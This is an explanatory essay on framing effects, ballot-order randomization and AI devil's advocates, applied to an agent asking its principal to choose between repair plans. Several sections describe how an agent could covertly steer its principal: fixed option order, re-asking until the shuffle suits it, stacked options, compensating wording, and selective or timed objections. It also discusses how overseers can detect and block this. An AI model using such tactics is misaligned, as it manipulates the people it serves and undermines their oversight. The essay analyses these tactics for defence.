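*Risk framing alters perception of benefit* (2011), from the American College of Physicians' publication I.M. Matters, describes a trial with doctors and patients that included a third format, the relative reduction in mortality, which presents a fall in the death rate from 15% to 12% as a 20% reduction. Among patients, 51.7% saw the treatment as more effective after reading survival rates, 66.8% after death rates and 89.3% after the relative reduction. Of those who read all three, 71.2% did. That is closer to the figure for death rates than to the one for survival rates,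 but it is also close to the average of the three, 69.3%. The article says the combined format led to the most accurate decisions, but the researchers had used that format as their standard for judging the others, so no other format could have been more accurate.

Averaging therefore describes one trial fairly well and several others poorly. Even when answers do fall halfway between those of the two groups, halfway may not be right. If people avoid surgery because they have counted the deaths twice, the halfway answer still partly reflects that mistake, and a better answer would be closer to the survival group's. If the two figures instead raise two real concerns, fear of dying in surgery and hope of living longer, people who see both may not weigh the concerns equally. Seeing both figures gives a principal better information, but an agent can't cite the mixed frame as proof that the answer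 is neutral.

### When one figure comes first

People often hear the two figures at different times. A patient may hear about survival from one doctor and mortality from another, and an agent may mention the lost records only after its principal has reacted to the recovered ones. *When Good Is Stickier Than Bad* (Sparks and Ledgerwood, 2017) examined whether the first frame still affects people after they hear the second. In earlier work by Ledgerwood and Boydstun, attitudes changed less when the wording switched from negative to positive than when it switched from positive to negative. People also took longer to convert a negative description into a positive one than the reverse. That earlier work dealt only with threatened losses, such as disease outbreaks.

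In the first experiment, 200 people read about a mental training program that either prevented memory loss or improved memory. Half learned that it succeeded 60% of the time, and half that it failed 40% of the time. They rated the program, read the same fact in the opposite wording as "additional information", and rated it again. Reading the negative wording first still affected the second rating of the program that prevented memory loss, as before, but for the program that improved memory, reading the positive wording first had this lasting effect.

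The second result did not replicate with a fruit extract for boosting energy. Sparks and Ledgerwood guessed that this was because most people know fruit extracts but few know mental training programs. They tested the role of novelty in three more experiments, including one in which they called the same product either a "strawberry extract" or a "polyphenolic compound". From the five experiments, they concluded that negative frames always linger more when people face a loss, and that positive frames linger more when people face an unfamiliar gain. They proposed this explanation only after a surprising result, but the later experiments tested it fairly.

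Cancer and failing disks both threaten losses. If the finding carries over, the opening frame will have a more lasting effect on the principal when an agent starts with "loses 400 records" and later adds "recovers 200" than when it starts with the recovery. However, the experiments measured attitudes to a single product, not choices between two options.

Carling, Kristoffersen and colleagues (2010) did measure choices in *The Effect of How Outcomes Are Framed on Decisions*. They recruited viewers of a Norwegian television program and asked them to imagine being a 40-year-old man with high blood pressure. Over ten years, about 70 in 1,000 such men develop cardiovascular disease, and the researchers assumed medication cuts this by a fifth, to 56. The same benefit raises the number who stay free of it from 930 to 944, which looks much less impressive. After deciding whether to take the medication,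 all 1,528 participants saw every presentation of the benefit in random order, along with more information about the condition, and decided again.

| What people saw first | Would take it at first | Would take it after seeing everything |
|---|---|---|
| Number who escape disease over ten years | 55.9% | 39.7% |
| Number who get disease over ten years | 66.4% | 45.8% |
| Number who get disease per year | 62.8% | 48.9% |
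| No information | 80.3% | 52.6% |

The gap between the two ten-year presentations fell from 10.5 points to 6.1. The remaining gap could be chance on its own, but the spread across all four groups is too large for that, so the first presentation still had some effect after people had seen all the figures. Part of that effect may have been reluctance to reverse a decision already made, which this design cannot separate from a lingering effect of the frame. The group that saw the positive figures made initial decisions closest to those people made later with more information, another case in which fuller information had a similar effect to the positive frame.

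Showing both figures at once should avoid some of this, because nobody forms a judgment or gives an answer between them. It cannot remove order completely, since people still read one figure before the other. None of these experiments tested the difference directly, which would mean giving one group both figures together and another group the same figures in two steps, then asking each group for a single decision at the end. But Sparks and Ledgerwood cite earlier studies in which two frames shown together had a different effect from the sum of their separate effects, so results from one arrangement may not hold for the other. An agent loses nothing by stating both figures before it asks for any answer.

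### What extra figures cost

A second figure gives people more to read, and more information can make a display harder to understand. van de Water, van Kleef and colleagues (2020), in *Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients*, reviewed 28 studies and describe several in which the simpler display did better:

- People compared risks more accurately and more quickly when a chart showed two treatment options instead of four.
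- People reported the total chance of survival more accurately from a picture chart of survivors alone than from one that also showed deaths and their causes. They did equally well with both charts at working out how much a treatment added to survival.
- People understood four picture charts better in two successive pairs than all at once.
- People reported more confusion when they read four ways of expressing the same benefit than when they read one.

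Most of these displays added options, causes of death or new statistics. A mixed frame adds only the count for the rest of the same 100 people, which seems to do less harm. In one experiment in the review, people gave slightly more correct answers with charts that labelled both the affected and the unaffected than with charts that labelled only the affected, though the difference was not significant. The people waiting for jury duty also understood the combined curves better than mortality curves alone. The main drawback may be that patients don't want the second figure. In one small study, 25 of the 26 people asked preferred the positive framing and one preferred the mixed framing.

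Fuller information can also change choices more than framing does. In the Norwegian experiment, the share willing to take the medication fell from 66.6% to 46.9% after everyone had seen all the material. In *How to Best Convey Information About Intensive/Comfort Care to the Family Members*, Gong, Xiao and colleagues (2018) asked 572 hospital patients and relatives in China to choose between intensive care and comfort care for an extremely premature baby. Participants received a brief description of the two kinds of care, then a detailed one. Some were given survival figures and others mortality figures.

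With outcomes given per 100 babies, the detail lowered the share choosing intensive care from 94.7% to 81.8% under the survival wording and from 90.7% to 81.4% under the mortality wording, so the gap between the wordings shrank from 4 points to 0.4. With outcomes per 77,000 babies, the detail had a similar effect on the share, but the gap shrank only from 6.9 points to 6.1. The printed questions for 77,000 babies also contain an error, since the mortality wording gives 770 survivors with severe disabilities and the survival wording implies 7,700. The error should have made intensive care look better to people who read the mortality wording, but they still chose it less often.

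Gong and colleagues recommend giving people detailed information so that their decisions are unbiased. Their figures show that detail changes decisions, but not that it removes bias. For instance, a description of how a baby dies in comfort care could have pushed people the other way.

### What writers of patient information are told to do

Not all guidance on framing recommends showing both figures. van de Water and colleagues advise clinicians to consider how a frame might affect the patient and to use numbers or pictures as well as words. They judged the studies too varied to support much more. *Framing the numerical findings of Cochrane plain language summaries* (Buljan, Tokalić and colleagues, 2020) cites recommendations to keep health information short and to frame results positively. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, does not require numbers in its plain-language summaries.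 When writers do include them, its standards call for absolute effects and natural frequencies, such as 4 out of 10 people.

Buljan and colleagues tested framing on 91 medical students, using summaries about common health problems. Some students read how many people a treatment had helped, and others read how many it had failed to help. The students understood both versions about equally well, and the wording had no clear effect on how willing they were to use the treatment. A single phrase may have had less influence here because the summaries were several paragraphs long and the students did not have to choose between two dangerous treatments.

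The advice to frame results positively has some support. People understood survival curves better than mortality curves, and in Norway the positive figures led to initial decisions that were closest to the better-informed ones. But always framing results positively, like making a forceful recommendation, closes the framing gap only by steering everyone the same way. If owners respond as people do to the disease problem, an agent that always wrote "recovers 200 records" would lead most of them to choose plan A.

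## Randomizing the order of options, from ballots to a single decision

An agent that describes both repair plans completely still has to list one of them first. Ballots have the same problem. Florida first lists candidates from the party that won the last governor's race, as Soule (2026) explains in *Why are Republicans listed first on Florida's ballots?* California sets the order by random draw and, for statewide offices, changes it from district to district. Researchers have used decades of these draws to measure the advantage of being listed first.

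### California's lottery

Until 1975, California law put incumbents first in most statewide elections. The state's Supreme Court then struck down that rule, along with alphabetical order, because each gave some candidates a standing advantage. The legislature replaced them with a lottery, which the California Secretary of State describes in these steps:

1. On the 82nd day before an election, officials draw the 26 letters of the alphabet at random. The law calls for identical opaque capsules in a container that officials have "shaken vigorously".
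2. The drawn order serves as the alphabet for that election, and it applies to every letter of a name. Campbell and Carlson first differ at their third letters, so their order depends on whether M or R came out earlier. In the draw that the California Secretary of State (2026) announced for the November 2026 election, R came 18th and M came 24th, which puts Carlson ahead.
3. For statewide offices, this order holds in the first of the state's 80 Assembly districts. In the second district the top name drops to the bottom and the others move up one place, and so on through all 80.

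In a race with five candidates, each therefore comes first in 16 districts. The names of candidates for Congress rotate the same way within their own districts. Names do not rotate in races for the state legislature, and local races also use a single order.

### What first place is worth

Ho and Imai (2008), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment*, studied 473 candidates in 80 statewide races between 1978 and 2002. They compared each candidate's vote share in districts where that candidate was listed first on the ballot with the candidate's share in all other districts. The table shows the average gain from being listed first, in percentage points. For party primaries, the gain is measured as a share of the party's own vote.

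| Candidates | General elections | Primaries |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 0.05 | 1.89 |
| Republican | −0.06 | 2.16 |
| Green | 0.56 | 3.15 |
| Libertarian | 0.23 | 6.59 |
| Nonpartisan | 1.95 | 3.44 |

For the two major parties, the gains from being listed first are indistinguishable from zero in general elections. The gains in primaries are large enough to matter, and in 7 of the 59 primaries that Ho and Imai checked, they may have exceeded the winner's margin. Ho and Imai attribute the pattern to the effort of reading, with voters working down the list until the next name no longer seems worth the trouble. Party labels make it easy to find a preferred candidate anywhere on the list, but they don't help in a primary, where all the candidates share one, or in a nonpartisan race, where there are none. The only nonpartisan office in the data was superintendent of education, so either the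 missing labels or the obscurity of the job could account for the result there.

Two recent studies of California's local elections, which are all nonpartisan, found similar gains from being listed first. In *Alphabet Soup*, Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard (2025) analyzed about 29,000 elections and estimated that first place adds 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points to a candidate's share of the vote and 4.7 to 5.8 points to the chance of winning. In *Rational Inattention and the Size of Government*, Firoozi and Carney (2025) put the gain in vote share at 1.51 points, but found that it is close to zero for mayors and reaches 4 points for obscure offices such as public finance officer. Both studies used the same archive of election results, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

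Some estimates are much larger. *A Bayesian take on ballot order effects* (2018) quotes a study by Darren Grant of the 2014 Texas primaries, where each county draws its own order. In judicial and other low-profile races, moving from last place to first added nearly ten points. This figure is not directly comparable with those from the California studies, because Grant compared first place with last, while they compared first place with all the other places together.

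Being listed first does not always help. The MIT Election Lab's *Ballot order effects* describes a study of California's 1998 general election in which some candidates lost votes by being listed first. Firoozi and Carney found that on lists of five or more names, the last name also gains, by about half as much as the first. They found no such gain on lists of three or four names, and an agent's lists are usually that short.

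Nobody has shown that these percentages carry over to an agent's questions. But order matters most when voters know little about the choices and have no labels to guide them. A shop owner choosing between two unfamiliar database repairs is in much the same position as a voter choosing a finance officer.

### Why one draw is not enough

Krosnick, Miller and Tichy reported that in the 2000 presidential election, George W. Bush's share of the vote in California was 9.5 points higher where he was listed first on the ballot than where he was listed last. Guidance from the Center for Civic Design (2025) still cites this as the largest known effect of ballot order.

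Ho and Imai showed that the districts with Bush at the top of the ballot also had more registered Republicans. Ballot order could not have caused this, because people had registered before they saw any ballot. The coincidence was possible because California makes only one random draw per election, and a fixed rotation from north to south then determines the order in every district. With seven candidates, Bush came first in every seventh district. When Ho and Imai compared first place with all the other positions, his advantage fell to about one point, which could easily be chance.

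An agent that alternates the order of two options could have the same problem. Suppose it asks about a repair every morning and a purchase every afternoon. Alternation would put the cautious option first for every repair and last for every purchase. Randomizing the order separately for each question keeps it from depending on the type of question.

### An equal share of the advantage

Rotation spreads the voters who take the first name they see about equally among the candidates, without reducing the number of such voters. Freeder and colleagues make this point about California's lottery, which ended the advantage of names near the start of the alphabet while "the underlying phenomenon remains".

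Even with equal turns at the top of the ballot, some candidates can gain more than others. Among non-incumbents, being listed first added 1.9 points for non-white candidates and 1.2 points for white ones. Freeder and colleagues suggest that a prominent position helps most when voters would otherwise overlook the candidate.

In a local race without rotation, one candidate gets the whole advantage of being listed first. Yuval Salant, who studied such races with Marc Meredith, told Kellogg Insight that in one election out of ten, the first candidate won only because of being listed first. The estimates by Freeder and colleagues imply a rate nearer one in twenty. Either way, some officials owe their jobs to the lottery that set the ballot order. Freeder and colleagues cite research on school boards in which educators were more likely to win if the lottery put them first. Where they won, teachers'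 salaries rose and fewer charter schools opened. The lottery gave every candidate an equal chance of being listed first, but its result still changed the district's policies.

A question to a single shop owner resembles the local race, because there is only one ballot, in one order. If the principal is a board of twelve people, the agent's software can show plan A first to six members and plan B first to the other six, so that members who pick whichever plan comes first roughly cancel each other out. With one owner, the order can vary only from one question to the next.

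### A thousand questions

Suppose an AI asks its principal 1,000 questions over a year. Each has two options, and the AI slightly prefers one of them. On 900 questions the principal has a settled view and gives the same answer in either order. On the other 100 the principal is undecided and takes whichever option comes first.

| Procedure | Undecided questions that go to the AI's favorite | Undecided questions that position decides |
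|---|---|---|
| AI's favorite always first | 100 | 100 |
| Random order | about 50 | 100 |
| Both orders, with no memory of the first answer | none yet: all 100 show up as reversals | none yet |

With a fixed order, the AI gets the answer it prefers on all 100 undecided questions without writing a false or slanted word. A random order removes this advantage, so the number will usually fall between 40 and 60, like the number of heads in 100 coin tosses. This is a large improvement for an overseer who worries that an AI is gradually steering its principal.

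The principal gains less from randomization, because it cancels a bias across many decisions but leaves it at full strength in each one. Position still decides all 100 questions, and the principal may believe that each answer reflected a judgment. The errors also balance only in number, not in importance. If one question concerns 600 customer records and another the color of a button, a lucky draw on the button does not make up for an unlucky one on the records.

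Random order makes the bias measurable. The principal will choose the first option in about half of the 900 settled questions, or 450, and in all 100 undecided ones, for a total of about 550 in 1,000. Doubling the excess over 500 gives an estimate of 100 questions decided by position, with a typical error of about 30. An overseer can make this estimate from the record of answers, without repeating any questions, but it does not identify which questions position decided.

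### Asking in both orders

The agent can find the undecided questions by asking each question twice, once in each order. If the principal picks whichever plan comes first both times, the order determined the choice. In the ideal case, this identifies all 100 undecided questions and none of the 900 settled ones.

Real principals remember their first answer. Someone who chose plan A a minute ago will probably look for it on the second list, either to be consistent or to save effort. If that happens on 60 of the 100 undecided questions, only 40 answers reverse, and the other 60 look like firm preferences even though the order of the options decided the first answer. The first list therefore still needs a random order, or the AI could get its favorite chosen in those 60 by always listing it first. A longer gap between the two askings would weaken the memory, but a failing disk may not last that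 long, and the owner may learn something that justifies a different answer. Two people who have not conferred could each answer one version, but a disagreement between them might reflect different values. Asking twice suits an AI model better, since it can answer the second version without any record of the first.

Asking everything twice also turns 1,000 questions into 2,000, and 900 of the repeats only confirm a preference the principal already had. An agent could ask a second time only when a decision is high-stakes and hard to undo. It could also repeat a random sample of 100 questions, which would turn up about 10 reversals if the principal didn't remember the first asking. That would show that a problem exists but leave most of the undecided questions undetected.

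A reversal also leaves the agent without an answer. If the owner picks plan A and then picks plan B when the order is swapped, neither plan stands out to them, and if asked a third time they would probably just pick whichever came first. The agent can supply a missing fact, such as which customers the 200 records belong to. It can also propose whichever step is easiest to undo, or ask whether the owner would like someone else to decide. If the owner's values do not rank the two plans, more facts may not help, and the owner may as well toss a coin. A coin toss is no better a way to choose than the random order was, but the owner then knows that the choice was made by chance.

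### Who runs the shuffle

A random draw protects the principal only if the questioner cannot influence it. Nicholas Caputo, a Democrat and the elected clerk of Essex County, New Jersey, drew party names to decide which party came first on the ballot. By 1984 the Democrats had won 40 of 41 draws. If each party had an even chance, the probability of the Democrats winning at least 40 would be about 1 in 52 billion.

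It was harder to prove that anything was wrong. In 1977 a court ordered Caputo to repeat a primary draw with cards instead of capsules, and he appealed, according to the legal database Leagle. A plaintiff in the later lawsuit, writing in the New Jersey Globe, suspected that Caputo had chilled or marked a capsule, but admitted not knowing how it was done. The state's Supreme Court remarked on "the otherworldly coincidence" but noted that the clerk had apparently complied with the law. Raw Story's *Republican sues over 'statistical impossibility' of NJ Democrats' winning streak* recounts that by the time the court ruled, in July 1985, the election was over and the case was moot. In Gothamist's *It's hard to tell the 'county line' is gone*, the election researcher Julia Sass Rubin recommends nonpartisan clerks and a computer that randomizes the order separately for each voting district.

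California's procedure gives less reason for suspicion. The California Secretary of State (2026) opened the August drawing to visitors and livestreamed it. Ho and Imai tested 23 of the state's past alphabets and found no sign of tampering. The draw also happens after candidates have filed, so nobody can use the result to decide whether to run.

The same safeguards can apply to software. Anthropic's developer documentation describes how Claude asks a user to choose between approaches. Claude writes the question and two to four options, and the developer's application displays them and sends back the label of the chosen option. Because the answer doesn't depend on position, the application can shuffle the options without telling Claude the order. It should do this after Claude has finished writing, because an agent that knew plan A would come second could describe it in stronger words to compensate.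 If the agent withdraws a question and asks it again, the application should keep the original order. Otherwise the agent could keep asking, with a new order each time, until the answer suited it.

Shuffling can also destroy information. In North Carolina, some ballots show party labels for certain contests and omit them for others. *Ballot Design and Electoral Outcomes* (Arlotto, Belloni and colleagues, 2025) studies voters who use the order of the parties in the labeled contests to guess candidates' parties in the unlabeled ones. If the two orders differ, these voters can vote for the wrong party. Similarly, an owner who has learned that the agent puts its recommendation first could mistake the first option for the recommendation after a shuffle. The application should therefore tell the owner that the order is random, and the agent should state any recommendation in words. Options with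 a natural sequence, such as repair budgets of $100, $500 and $2,000, are easier to read unshuffled.

### What a fair shuffle leaves alone

Randomizing the order of options does not remove the effect of their wording. The framing gap persisted in DeKay's replication, which randomized the order, and a verb such as "rescues" favors plan A whether it comes first or second.

The agent's choice of options can even bias the shuffle. Suppose it lists two slightly different versions of plan A and one plan B. A fair shuffle puts a version of plan A first two-thirds of the time, so about 67 of 100 undecided answers go to plan A instead of 50. With three versions of plan A, the figure rises to 75. The application could prevent this by shuffling groups of similar options, but someone other than the agent would have to decide which options are similar.

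Randomizing the order of options does not help when the agent leaves out the best one. For example, if the shop has an old backup that holds most of the records, the best plan may be to restore it and attempt neither repair. Anthropic's documentation explains how an application can add an "Other" choice with space for the user's own answer, which lets an owner who remembers the backup suggest it.

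## An assigned devil's advocate in group decisions

If the agent leaves the old backup out of its question, someone whose job is to object might bring it up. Committees have long given one member that job, and researchers have recently given it to language models. In several experiments, assigning an objector improved decisions on problems with a correct answer, but none of the experiments described here measured a framing gap.

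### A critic or a rival plan

The Catholic Church created the role of devil's advocate in 1587. When it considered someone for sainthood, one official argued in favor and the devil's advocate argued against, for instance by claiming the candidate's miracles were fraudulent. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tells this history in *Spirituality & Health*'s "How to Make the Best Decisions" (2018). The Church dropped the traditional position in 1983. When it later considered Mother Teresa, instead of assigning someone to argue against her, it invited a sincere critic, the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud.

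In a modern group, a devil's advocate attacks the option the group favors and need not propose another. In dialectical inquiry, the critic also argues for a full counterproposal. If the shop's owner leans towards plan A, a devil's advocate might ask how anyone knows that 200 records are recoverable. A critic using dialectical inquiry would also defend plan B, or a plan to restore the backup.

Early comparisons of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry were inconclusive. Cosier found no significant overall difference, though the results of dialectical inquiry seemed to depend on the context of the decision. Schweiger and colleagues called earlier findings equivocal. They saw signs that the order of presentation had affected results and questioned how experimenters had implemented both methods. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes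 and Performance*, had 25 groups work on a complicated planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions than groups using dialectical inquiry but took longer to finish their plans.

Either method seems to be better than having no critic. Valacich and Schwenk write in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* that, in past research, both improved group performance over expert-based approaches that involved no conflict. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than those who were not. However, the benefit could come from the structure these techniques add to a discussion rather than from the dissent, as Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) point out in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*.

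### Dissent from someone who means it

Nemeth doubted that role-played dissent has the same effect as sincere dissent, and began testing this in 1998. In the first experiment, four people sat at a table divided by partitions and discussed a personal injury case by computer. They could award anything from "$1 to $75,000" to more than $525,000, and everyone's initial award was below $150,000. Each participant then read messages that seemed to come from the other three but were written by the experimenters. Two of the three always agreed with the participant. The third either agreed, sincerely argued for a high award, or argued for one because the experimenter had requested a devil's advocate. The dissenter's arguments were the same in both cases.

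Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter had the most thoughts of their own, and they considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate had more thoughts supporting their original position. A devil's advocate is meant to make people examine the weaknesses of their favorite option, but here the role seemed to have the opposite effect.

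In the second experiment, groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and an accomplice typed the same scripted objections in every version. The accomplice was either a sincere dissenter or one of three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose own view was unknown, one known to disagree with the assigned argument, or one known to believe it. Only sincere dissent led participants to suggest more solutions, and more creative ones, after the discussion. Even the advocate known to believe the argument made no significant difference. Nemeth's explanation is that people engage differently with someone playing a role because they can't persuade that person to abandon it.

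Both experiments used scripts, so the dissenter was never sincere, and only participants' beliefs about the dissenter varied. If an application labels a model "devil's advocate", the owner knows that the model's objections are role-play, which may weaken them. Presenting the objections as the model's own conviction might work better, but it would deceive the owner if the model was only following an instruction to object.

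The number of thoughts and solutions a group produces is also weak evidence of how well it decides. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues measured decisions directly, using hidden-profile problems. In these, each group member knows some facts that the others don't, and the group can identify the best option only by combining what its members know. In the original 1985 experiment by Stasser and Titus, 83% of groups chose the best option when every member had all the facts, compared with 18% when the facts were divided.

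Schulz-Hardt and colleagues gave 135 groups of three a hidden-profile task with four job candidates. Groups whose members all started with the same wrong favorite hardly ever found the right candidate. Groups that started in disagreement did significantly better even when nobody favored the right candidate, and better still when somebody did. A lone dissenter helped as much as a three-way split. Disagreement helped mainly because it led groups to discuss the candidates more intensively. No one was assigned to dissent, so the experiment shows that real disagreement helps but not that an assigned critic would help less.

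An application could look for real disagreement by asking a second model for its recommendation before showing it the first model's. If the two differed, the owner would have two independent views to compare. If they agreed, the owner would hear no objection, and two models with similar training might overlook the same backup.

### A language model as the critic

Playing devil's advocate can make a person unpopular, which is less of a problem for an AI. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) made what they call a first attempt to give the role to a language model. They had 350 people, in 120 small groups, predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each group judged eight defendants with advice from a prediction program called RiskComp. The researchers had deliberately excluded Black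 defendants with relatively few prior offenses from its training data. In the experiment, RiskComp was right 37.5% of the time for these defendants and 62.5% for the rest.

The devil's advocate, which ran on GPT-3.5, came in four versions. It opposed either the group's initial majority or RiskComp's advice, and it either posted three questions at the start or took part throughout. The interactive versions replied with a challenge whenever a new message both analyzed the case and agreed with the position they opposed.

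Only the interactive critic of RiskComp's advice made groups significantly more accurate than groups without a critic (*p* = 0.047). Opposing the majority, the traditional form of the role, had no significant effect. Neither result is strong. With four independent comparisons, at least one would reach significance by chance nearly one time in five. The improvement also came mainly on the familiar kinds of defendant, rather than on those for whom RiskComp was usually wrong. Only 17 groups had the interactive critic of the majority, so the experiment could easily have missed a benefit from it.

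The critics barely changed how hard people found the work. Workload ratings differed only on how successful people felt. Members of the most accurate groups rated themselves lowest, at 4.11 out of 5, compared with 4.42 in groups whose critic had questioned RiskComp only at the start. They also found their teammates' information less useful than people without a critic did. Chiang and colleagues suspect that constant argument caused some discomfort. An agent that dropped its critic whenever the principal seemed dissatisfied might therefore lose a critic that was improving accuracy.

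People can also ignore an AI that objects. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) formed 24 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior" whose bonus supposedly depended on the seniors. The groups chose a team leader or a contractor, and neither choice had a correct answer. Juniors were more satisfied with the outcome when GPT-4o posted counterarguments every eight turns, but across the whole experiment, about 80% of decisions went the way the seniors preferred.

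In another version, juniors could send their objections privately to the AI, which reworded them and posted them as its own. The objections were sincere, but the seniors thought they came from the AI itself. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one senior said. Juniors rated how safe they felt disagreeing at 3.17 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.25 without any AI. They also reported somewhat more mental demand and time pressure. The result fits Nemeth's finding that people's response to an objection depends on whether they think someone means it. In an earlier study of AI devil's advocates, *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior said "it's better to use less energy" if the outcome is the same anyway.

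A written list of prompts may achieve much of what an AI critic does. Han and Martelaro (2026), in *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, asked 45 design students to redesign a city website for reporting potholes and similar problems. After a first draft, 15 students reflected on their own, 15 read prompts about conflicts between the people affected, and 15 faced an AI that attacked their ideas from those people's viewpoints. Students who reflected on their own then edited an average of 0.5 ideas, compared with 1.6 for those who read the prompts and 1.9 for those who faced the AI. The prompt and AI groups did not differ significantly, though with so few students the study could have missed a moderate difference. Students who read the prompts also added fewer new ideas than those who reflected on their own.

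### Hiring with the facts split three ways

*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest improvement in accuracy. In its hidden-profile task, 138 groups of three each chose one of three candidates for a faculty job. Each candidate was rated average, good or exceptional on ten attributes, such as teaching and citations. Candidate A was the right choice because A had the most exceptional ratings, with four, while B and C had three each. All three members of a group saw four of the attributes, and each member saw two more that the others didn't. Before the discussion, one member's information favored A, another's B and the third's C.

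The groups chatted for at least five minutes and then voted. The researchers counted a group as correct only if all three members chose candidate A. A third of the groups had no help, a third had an AI facilitator that messaged each member privately, and a third had one that posted to the whole group. The facilitator didn't know which candidate was right. After each message, GPT-5 scored three possible interventions from 0 to 100: a summary of the discussion, a nudge to a quiet member, and a devil's advocate message. The facilitator sent the highest-scoring intervention if its score was above 70. The devil's advocate message scored higher when members agreed quickly and nobody raised objections.

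| | No facilitator | Private facilitator | Shared facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that agreed on the right candidate | 15 of 46 (32.6%) | 26 of 46 (56.5%) | 26 of 46 (56.5%) |
| Privately held facts about that candidate mentioned, on average | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Participants who saw a summary | – | 98% | 100% |
| Participants who saw a nudge | – | 22% | 59% |
| Participants who saw a devil's advocate message | – | 56% | 76% |

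The 24-point gain is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.009 with the two kinds of facilitator combined), but its true size could be much smaller or larger. The facilitator had no detectable effect on participants' answers to any of the five NASA-TLX questions about mental effort. With 138 people in each condition, a large effect would have shown up.

This gain can't be attributed to the devil's advocate, because no group had it without the other two interventions. Nearly everyone saw a summary, but 44% of people with a private facilitator and 24% of those with a shared one never saw a devil's advocate message. Comparing the groups that received these messages with those that didn't would not isolate their effect, because the facilitator sent them to groups that seemed to be agreeing too quickly.

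The summaries could explain much of the improvement. The template for writing them listed how many exceptional ratings the group had mentioned for each candidate. That count determined the right answer, so the summaries supplied part of the arithmetic the group needed. A summary of the records question could list what each plan recovers and loses, but no count would show which plan was right.

The facilitator also seems to have helped groups agree, which is an odd result for a devil's advocate. Facilitated groups sent nearly 60% more messages of agreement and were more likely to vote unanimously. Because only unanimous votes could count as correct, some of the gain may reflect easier agreement rather than better reasoning. In Córdova and colleagues' data, among groups where at most one member had seen or heard enough to identify A as the best candidate, 6 of 28 succeeded without a facilitator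 and 25 of 56 with one. Easier agreement is useful when a group settles on the right candidate, but for a board choosing between two plans, the facilitator might only produce agreement sooner. Córdova and colleagues leave open whether their facilitator would help when no answer is correct.

### When no answer is correct

Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, tested AI objections on two moral dilemmas: whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, and whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley and save the five. The 130 participants, aged 19 to 28 or 65 to 83, rated the sacrifice on a six-point scale from "definitely inappropriate" to "definitely appropriate". They then read aloud a ChatGPT counterargument shown in a recording and rated the sacrifice again. The researchers had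 prepared arguments for both sides of each dilemma, so that the AI could oppose whichever side a participant took.

In the first dilemma, 32.3% of participants moved to the other side of the scale, and in the second, 36.9% did. In both dilemmas, people who found the judgment difficult were more likely to reverse it. Low confidence predicted reversals only in the first dilemma. In the footbridge dilemma, people with lower scores on a test of cognitive ability were also more likely to reverse their judgment. General trust in AI made no detectable difference.

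The study had no group that simply answered twice, so some of these people might have changed their answers anyway. It also had no group that heard the objections from a person. A single step on the scale, from "somewhat inappropriate" to "somewhat appropriate", counted as a reversal. Tamura and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish sensible reconsideration from undue persuasion. But the AI argued for pushing the man with some participants and against it with others, so its success does not show that it led people towards a better answer.

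Frequent reversals would also make a devil's advocate look like a remedy for framing effects. Suppose 72% of owners choose plan A under the gain wording and 22% under the loss wording, as students chose the sure program in the disease problem. An AI then argues against each owner's choice, and a fraction *r* of the owners on each side reverse. A starting share *p* for plan A becomes

*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*r* = *r* + *p*(1 − 2*r*)

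The framing gap therefore shrinks to 1 − 2*r* times its original size. If a third of the owners reverse, the shares become 57% and 41%, and the gap falls from 50 points to 17. The gap would shrink this much even if owners reversed at random, regardless of the wording.

Asking the same owners under both wordings would reveal the difference. When McKenzie and colleagues did this with the disease problem, about four-fifths of people gave the same answer both times. If a random third of owners then reversed their answers after each question, only about 53% would have matching answers. A critic that corrected for the wording would raise the share above four-fifths.

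Another test is to have the AI argue against the owner's second answer too. An owner who changed plans for a good reason should usually stick with the new plan, while one who keeps reversing is probably following the latest argument. Asking what changed the owner's mind also helps. "The 400 lost records include this year's unpaid invoices" is a fact the owner can check and may not have known, while a more vivid description of angry customers adds nothing to check. An unsure owner may have followed the AI's wording or may have no settled preference that an objection could bring out, so low confidence doesn't show which is the case.

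An objection could still partly correct the framing. An AI that attacks plan A after a question with a gain wording will probably mention the 400 lost records, the half of the description the agent left out. But the owner hears this only after choosing a plan, and as part of an argument for changing that choice. A complete description would have given the owner the same fact before the first answer.

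### Steering by opposition

An AI adviser that always opposes the owner's current favorite can still steer the decision if it argues better against some plans than others. Suppose that 50 owners first choose plan A and 50 choose plan B. A mild objection to plan A changes the minds of 10% of those who chose it, while a forceful objection to plan B changes the minds of a third. Plan A ends up with about 62 owners, even though the AI opposed everyone's first choice.

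With three or more options, the adviser can also choose which rival to promote. Córdova and colleagues instructed their model to "select another candidate that can rival the consensus" and to give strong reasons for that candidate. Although this role is called a devil's advocate, it is closer to dialectical inquiry than to plain devil's advocacy. Their model had no reason to prefer any candidate, but an agent that favored plan C could present it as the rival to plan A when advising one owner and as the rival to plan B when advising another.

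The model in that experiment decided when a group needed an objection. An agent with the same freedom could also use timing to steer its owner, by objecting whenever the owner leaned towards plan B and raising no objections to plan A. If it could object repeatedly, it could continue until the owner chose plan A.

An agent that wants plan A could word the question so that the owner first picks plan B, expecting the critic to push the owner to plan A. Exploiting the rule this way would be harder because, by the formula above, it backfires unless more than half of owners reverse their first choice. The agent would do better to make plan A look good from the start.

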